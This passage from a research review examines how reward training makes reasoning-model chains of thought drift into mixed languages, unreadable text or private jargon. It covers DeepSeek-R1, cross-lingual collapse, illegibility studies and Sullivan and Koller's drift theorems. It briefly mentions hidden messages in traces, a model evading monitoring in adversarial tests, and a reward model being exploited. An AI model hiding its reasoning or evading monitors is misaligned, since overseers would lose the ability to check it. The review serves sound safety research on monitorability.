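Apart from TrufLL, these experiments mainly measure whether answers are correct, so they are much better evidence of when a model can learn from reward than of whether its text stays fluent. The chess models use 81 tokens and no natural language, and Shen and colleagues note that reasoning in chess does not depend on fluency. The addition task uses a fixed layout. The six general benchmarks in the school-mathematics study would probably have detected a complete loss of language, but not repetitive or awkward solutions.

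There is also little evidence about models pretrained on between zero and 4 billion tokens, the range in which a model presumably learns much of its grammar. By 4 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues' model had been trained on far more text than any of the dialogue and translation agents of the late 2010s.

Martin and colleagues' results show that equally accurate policies can differ greatly in fluency. On the pictures of blocks, two policies that started from random weights both got the intended answer 17% of the time. The one trained on reward alone wrote jumbled lists of words such as "size", "sphere" and "small", with a perplexity of about a million. The other, trained with a KL penalty towards the outside language model, had a perplexity of 28, slightly lower than the supervised policy's.

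## Reasoning models trained from a base model

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Developers train these models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. This reward does not depend on the wording of the trace, whereas in RLHF awkward writing can lower the reward, or raise it if the reward model is flawed. Experiments with correctness rewards therefore show how well starting from a pretrained model keeps text readable when the reward does not depend on readability. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, where bad text can receive a higher reward than good text.

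### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base in this way. The model has 671 billion parameters and had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used rules to compute the reward, which gave equal weight to a correct answer in mathematics, coding or logic and to putting the trace and the answer between the required tags.

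Training included a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. At that weight, each extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds under the optimal policy by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the reference model has almost no influence on the choice between a wrong answer and a correct one, and matters mainly among texts with equal rewards. The researchers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the base model was the reference for only the first 400 of 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the policy's changes but could not keep it near its starting point.

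Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces became much longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. But the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek's researchers think the switching may come from the mixture of languages in the base model's training text. If so, starting from a pretrained model contributed to the problem.

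Mixing languages is a much milder problem than the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from GPT-2 without a penalty. Someone who knows both languages might be able to follow a mixed reasoning trace, and bilingual people also switch languages when they talk.

### The supervised start and language reward in R1

DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
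2. They trained it on rewards for correct answers, plus a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.
3. They fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, much of it generated by the model from stage 2. They removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. They trained on rewards again, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

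Stage 3 restarted from the base model's weights instead of continuing from stage 2. This resembles Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning, in which a copy of the model that has not drifted is trained on the output of a teacher that has.

The table compares R1-Zero with the model after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often another language model rates the tested model's answers above a baseline's.

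| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 87.6% |

R1 finished slightly ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and far ahead in competitive programming, but 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. The researchers attribute the weak reasoning scores after stage 1 to the small number of examples. These comparisons don't show how much readability itself reduced performance, because R1 and R1-Zero also differ in their training data and rewards.

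In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward, after it had learned from the same initial examples as R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the traces stayed consistent in language, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and accuracy in coding fell slightly. So the supervised start did not prevent language mixing by itself, but adding the language reward did. However, the reward only counts words, so a trace written entirely in English can satisfy it and still make no sense.

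A familiar RLHF problem recurred in stage 4. In a run that used the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. The researchers therefore used this kind of reward only in the last few hundred steps. They also lowered the sampling temperature for this stage because higher values led to incoherent text.

### Switching to English for higher accuracy

Language mixing can end in a complete switch to another language, which *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls cross-lingual collapse. Its experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained three small models with rewards for correct answers. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the results do not show what a base model would do. The table gives accuracy on translated test questions and the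 share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the question's language.

| Model | Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
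| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 0.3% |

OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, switched to English for all five languages. The two multilingual models kept Chinese and Japanese almost intact and did worse with languages that are rarer in training text. Rarity does not fully explain this, because Llama stopped using Ukrainian and mostly kept Thai, while Qwen did the reverse.

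The proposed mechanism is that the policy occasionally reasons in English, those attempts succeed more often, and training reinforces them. As an illustration, suppose 1% of attempts are in English, English attempts succeed 75% of the time and Ukrainian ones 55%, and each round of training refits the policy to its successful attempts. The odds that an attempt is in English then grow by a factor of 75/55 per round. English makes up 18% of attempts after 10 rounds, 51% after 15 and 83% after 20, so the change looks sudden even though the advantage is constant. In the actual Ukrainian run with Llama, most of the switch to English and most of the gain in accuracy happened between steps 100 and 250.

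Training on harder problems made a switch away from Korean more likely. After 2,000 training steps on GSM8K alone, 94% of Qwen's words were still in Korean. When the training also included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on MATH500, a harder test, was 46.7% instead of 27.1%.

Several changes to the training kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian, but they all lowered its accuracy:

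| Change to training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Sample only from the most likely tokens (top 80% of probability) | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Lower the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Train on four languages, including English | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Even so, these runs kept more than half of the original 17-point gain in accuracy. A reward for using Ukrainian, modelled on DeepSeek's, also prevented the collapse and reduced the gain.

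Cross-lingual collapse differs from a loss of fluency. The traces can be in good English, and an English language model would give them a high likelihood, but a student who reads only Ukrainian can't use them to see how the model solved the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can prevent language switching in some cases. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that had never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. They used about 118,000 examples, mostly in Greek, half of which included reasoning traces. The models then reasoned in the question's language about 98% of the time. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers regardless of language, the rate for Greek was still 98.2%.

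One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that the reward does not favour switching to English if attempts in English are no more accurate than attempts in Greek. On 1,000 Greek questions, one original model scored 77.2% without reasoning in Greek, and the best fine-tuned version scored 76.5%. This comparison is rough, since changing only the random seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points. Training may also have sampled too few English attempts for any advantage in accuracy to matter.

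### Illegible traces across 14 models

Other traces are hard to read in any language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave coherent final answers. Traces from Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. R1's traces were often illegible despite its supervised start and language reward.

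The models produced more illegible text on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. The difference between sizes is some evidence against the idea that a stronger starting model keeps text legible, though it does not establish that size was the cause.

Jose also cut off traces at a threshold of legibility and had the models continue from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. They might carry information in a form people can't read, or they might only give the network more steps to compute. The models may also have done worse because they had never had to answer from a trace cut so short. Removing an equal amount of readable text would help to separate these explanations. Jose considers several possible reasons for the illegible text, including hidden messages, leftover tokens that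 no longer have a use and accidents of training.

### Guessing an answer from part of a trace

Finished models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training made the traces illegible. Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller ran a more controlled comparison in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, dated October 2026. They trained each of three small base models on GSM8K in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and with rewards for correct answers. They ran each combination with five random seeds, 30 runs in total.

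They set aside cases where a policy exploits a flawed reward by repeating words, which they regard as a separate problem. Their interest was in new ways of using language that the model itself may still be able to follow. One Llama trace, for example, refers to the cost of a dog when the question is about the cost of grooming it. To measure how well others could follow a trace, they used this test:

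1. The trained model writes a trace and an answer to a new question.
2. The researchers cut the trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace, without seeing the question, and guess the answer.
4. The score is how often a guess matches the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

They then subtracted the scores for supervised traces from those for reward-trained traces and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the reward-trained traces were harder to follow.

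| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first of several answers correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
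| Difference when other seeds are the readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

After answering, the untrained models went on to invent more questions and answers, but the reward counted only the last answer. The first two rows cover separate cases, and they add up to about 61% of cases in which Qwen had already found the right answer before training. Much of what it learned from the reward was therefore to stop writing once it had answered.

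Sullivan and Koller think this explains why Qwen's traces stayed as legible as the supervised ones. If a model can already solve a problem in ordinary language, training only has to strengthen that ability. Llama and Gemma had to find solutions they had almost never produced, and the reward did not discourage unusual wording.

The sampling numbers make this plausible. Training used groups of 64 or 128 attempts per question. At the base models' average accuracy on the last answer, 64 attempts would include about 13 successes for Qwen, one for Llama and fewer than one for Gemma. When only one attempt succeeds, training reinforces everything in it, including any odd phrases, whereas an odd phrase in one of 13 successes gets only a small share of the reinforcement.

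Gemma does not fit this pattern neatly, since it was the weakest model but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Gemma succeeded too rarely for its weights to move far. If so, drift might be greatest on tasks of moderate difficulty, but three models are too few to test that. Qwen was also larger and had different pretraining, so its existing ability may not be the only reason for its result.

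Because the checkpoints are matched, differences in accuracy probably don't explain the results. The size of the effect is harder to judge. If each tenth of the trace counts as one unit in the area, Llama's −0.24 corresponds to an average gap of less than 3 percentage points, though the gap could be larger near the end.

The test also measures how early a trace reveals its answer, so even a clear solution would score badly if it reached the final number only in its last sentence. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate the dataset's solutions, and the readers, none of which were human, may have seen that style in their training. Because the test compares two trained models, it does not show whether reward training made the text less readable than the base model's writing.

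In a second version of the test, the reader had the same starting point and training method as the model that wrote the trace, but a different seed. For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained models followed one another's traces less well than supervised models did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If that holds for larger models, a developer could not rely on a second model trained the same way to check the first one's reasoning.

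### What the drift theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems. If P is the distribution of human language for a task and π is the model, they define language drift as

LD(π) = E[KL(P‖π)],

where the average is over questions and the divergence covers the trace and the answer together. The order of the two distributions is the reverse of that in the RLHF penalty, so drift is large when the policy rarely writes something that people do write.

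The following criticisms are analysis based on their definitions and proofs. In the earlier example with three replies, a policy that always gives the neutral reply has a KL(π‖β) of 0.51. The reverse divergence, KL(β‖π), is infinite because the policy gives the other two replies zero probability. The policy's text is still ordinary, so infinite drift in this sense can mean a loss of variety without any loss of readability.

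The first theorem states that training on correct answers allows unlimited drift. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like trace, followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls, but drift increases without limit. This shows that such a sequence of models exists, not that a training algorithm would follow it, and Sullivan and Koller say explicitly that the reward permits drift without causing it. The proof would also work with the most human-like trace, since drift becomes infinite whenever the probability of every other trace falls to zero.

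The second theorem gives supervised fine-tuning a finite limit, because its loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text, grows without bound as the model's probability for that text approaches zero. But the limit may be too high to matter, since it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. A ratio of 10 for each of 100 tokens would be 10¹⁰⁰ for the whole text. A model could also stay within the limit while learning to imitate unreadable examples.

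According to the third theorem, any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, however they reason about it, and that the model's traces read exactly like theirs. Only its accuracy changes:

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.60 nats |
| 100% | Infinite |

A policy earns the highest reward only if it never gives a wrong answer. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, the drift of such a policy is infinite by definition, even though the wording of its reasoning has not changed. But 99.99% accuracy requires very little drift. The theorem therefore does not establish that better reasoning must be harder to read.

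Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, human-like traces would mostly lead to wrong answers, so if a model wrote those traces and then answered correctly, its words would no longer mean what they seem to mean. This is reasonable for very hard problems, but a new and correct argument can also be written in plain language. They acknowledge that the theorem does not establish how much drift is needed for a useful gain in accuracy, and their experiments do not test this. The drops in performance observed with R1's language reward and in the Ukrainian runs are better evidence of a trade-off, though only for the choice of language.

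### The dispute over whether illegible reasoning is normal

Sullivan and Koller expect more drift as developers train models on harder problems. Other researchers think the strangest traces come from particular training choices, and that better training would produce clearer and more useful text.

Much of the argument is about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, whose traces sometimes repeated words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" for no obvious reason. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* notes that o3's traces were much harder to understand than those of later OpenAI models. Models from other developers have also surpassed o3 with traces much closer to ordinary English. If strong reasoning depended on illegible text, traces should have become less legible as models improved.

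Some apparent private codes may be imitations of human notes. In long traces, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and shortens words. The abbreviations often save no tokens, which is evidence against reading them as an efficient new language that developed because training penalised length. For this model, "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage of 92 tokens takes only 89 when written with full words. Chinese phrases in model traces also occasionally contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a typical mistake by people who type Chinese phonetically. If the traces do imitate human notes, reward training has moved the model towards a less polished part of its pretraining text.

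Training can also spread useless text by accident, since it reinforces everything in a successful attempt. When Meta trained a coding model, gibberish became rarer at first but could increase later, when some successful attempts contained it. Illegible text can therefore appear without improving the reasoning. If this is the cause, removing the text might do little harm, which is hard to reconcile with Jose's 53% drop unless much of that drop came from the act of cutting rather than the loss of the text.

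The main reply is that readable traces from a finished model do not show what reward training does by itself. R1's developers used supervised examples and a language reward because R1-Zero had been hard to read. Anthropic has said that it rewarded earlier Claude models partly on their reasoning, and that it initially trained later models on traces from the earlier ones. That training may be why their reasoning is legible. But if unseen training can explain every readable model, no finished model could be evidence against the claim that drift is normal.

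The history of o3 supports parts of both positions. The long repetitions seem to have come mostly from supervised safety training, after the main reward training, which fits the view that specific choices produced the worst text. However, traces from before that stage show that o3 was already using familiar words in new senses, much as the dialogue and translation agents had. This odd vocabulary was frequent. On graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in ordinary web text.

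Newer models have not improved steadily either. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the reasoning fell into loops. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the phrase "Ear illusions". The clipped style of Claude models is irritating jargon but still understandable, and Sullivan and Koller describe tools that turn it into plain English, for example by changing "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to "Only owners can merge."

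Readability is only part of what makes a trace useful for checking a model. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported no evidence of reasoning hidden within ordinary text, although the model could evade monitoring in adversarial tests.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a good starting point helps. It measures whether a reasoning trace affects the model's answer and whether an outside checker could reach the same answer from the trace. Both measures improved during reward training when supervised learning came first. Together with the Greek experiment, this suggests that drift is not inevitable when the reward covers only the answer, although DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model shows that a supervised start is not always enough to prevent it.

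A more decisive experiment would start from one base model, vary only the supervised examples, and train for a long time on hard problems without any reward for readable traces. Researchers would then need to publish randomly chosen traces and test whether people can follow them. R1-Zero is the closest large example, but it covers only one starting point.
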